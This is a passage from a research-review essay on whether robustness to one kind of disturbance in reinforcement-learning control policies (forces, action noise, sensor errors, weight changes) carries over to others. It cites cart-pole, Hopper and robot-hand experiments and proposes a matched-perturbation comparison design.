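In an early test, robustness to forces carried over little to action errors, and vice versa. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, trained policies to balance a pole on a cart. They compared ordinary PPO with training against an adversary that pushed the pole and training against a group of adversaries that disturbed the actions. The table gives the error in the cart and pole's position, where lower is better. For each adversarial method, it uses the adversary strength that worked best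 against the kind of disturbance used in training.

| Training | No disturbance | Action noise | Force on the pole | Pole length and masses × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.22 | 0.26 | 20.1 | 17.6 |
| Adversary pushes the pole | 2.98 | 2.28 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Adversaries disturb actions | 0.21 | 0.26 | 19.6 | 16.9 |

Training against forces improved the policy's performance under forces and with a changed plant, but worsened it under action noise and with no disturbance. Training against action errors had almost no effect, partly because PPO already performed well under them.

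Randomising the pole's length and the masses during training carried over more widely. In a separate set of runs, it cut the error under external forces from 20.6 to 2.3. But on a simulated quadrotor, the same approach had no clear advantage.

The ranking of methods can reverse depending on how a policy's visual input changes. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for a simulated robot hand, where the methods PIE-G and SGQN both reached nearly 90% success in training. PIE-G succeeded in 60% of trials and SGQN in 32% when colours were strongly altered, but SGQN did better when the camera view was strongly altered, succeeding in 51% of trials compared with 16% for PIE-G.

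In the broadest recent comparison, Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust methods and two ordinary ones on Hopper, applying the same 22 disturbances to methods that learn in the simulator and methods that learn from recordings. Among those that learn in the simulator, a method that randomised gravity, body size and motor strength did best under changed dynamics, as intended, but also under delays. A method designed to withstand false readings did best under false readings and also under altered actions. Some robustness therefore carried over to other disturbances, but a method's intended target didn't reliably predict where it would do well.

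Differences in training make these results hard to interpret. The method for false readings had a memory of 100 steps and trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. The randomising method used a different base algorithm. These differences could explain some of the carry-over.

None of those disturbances changes the policy's weights. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) combined weight changes with attacks on observations. They trained PPO policies for three simulated robots, then deleted weights according to their size. Deleting the smallest weights hurt performance with and without an attack. On Hopper and Walker2d, deleting weights above certain sizes improved performance in both conditions. On HalfCheetah, deleting weights in some middle ranges helped without an attack, but most such deletions hurt performance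 under attack.

The effect of a weight change can therefore depend on what else has gone wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether policies that tolerate weight changes also tolerate false readings, because that would require comparing many policies on the same robot. The deletions also removed very different numbers of weights. Most weights were small, so even a low deletion threshold removed most of the network.

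Other evidence suggests that some kinds of robustness occur together. Using SAM to train against weight changes also helped against action noise, and the coarsely rounded policies of Kresse and Lampert also withstood sensor noise. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* rewards policies for predictable behaviour. Its policies did better than the alternatives under action noise and changes in mass, but did better under sensor noise only when the noise was small.

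### A fair comparison

In tests by Gu and colleagues on HalfCheetah, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced a PPO policy's return by 84% when added to the observations and by 34% when added to the actions. Using the same amount of noise doesn't make this comparison fair because, as Wibowo and colleagues point out, equal standard deviations may not be equally strong changes. A better starting point is to scale each perturbation until it changes the policy's actions by the same amount.

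Even then, the timing and pattern of the errors matter. In the table, every perturbation changes the running example's action by a root-mean-square of 0.14 over the states the unperturbed loop visits. The gain is 0.5 and the random pushes have a standard deviation of 1.

| Perturbation | Change in the mean squared state |
|---|---|
| New random action error at each step | +2% |
| New random gain error at each step | +2% |
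| Constant action error | +11% |
| Worst action error of size 0.14 at each step | about +27% |
| Gain fixed 0.1 too low | +42% |
| Gain fixed 0.1 too high | −20% |

Random errors redrawn at each step do little harm because they partly cancel. The low gain does more harm than the adversary because the action error it causes grows with the state and exceeds 0.14 when the state is large. Researchers should therefore report the largest change in the action as well as the average. They should also test each perturbation both fixed for the whole run and redrawn at each step.

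Glossop and colleagues found that the timing of sensor errors mattered a lot on the cart-pole task. All their policies performed fairly well under random sensor noise, and a brief false reading barely affected them even when it was very large. But sensor errors that rose and fell in a repeating sawtooth pattern soon made every policy fail.

*OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, already includes much of this design. It perturbs actions, observations, rewards, gravity, friction and the hands' starting position, with random noise and constant shifts at three strengths. But it uses the same three numerical strengths for actions and observations instead of choosing strengths with matching effects, and it doesn't perturb the policy's weights.

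A full comparison would need several dozen policies with about the same undisturbed return, produced by methods that share a base algorithm and use the same amount of training. Researchers would test each policy with matched perturbations to its weights, observations and actions. They would use both random perturbations and the worst ones a search can find, with the same search effort for weights, observations and actions.

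The comparison should also include payloads, weak motors and delays, with magnitudes taken from real machines. Chen and colleagues did this for their battery-inserting robot, finding a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of 0.02 radians in its logs. Their simulated tests covered both milder and harsher conditions.

The researchers would then calculate the rank correlation between the policies' losses under each pair of perturbations. If policies trained with neither weight changes nor delays showed a high correlation between their losses under weight changes and their losses under a real delay, that would be direct evidence that the first can predict the second.
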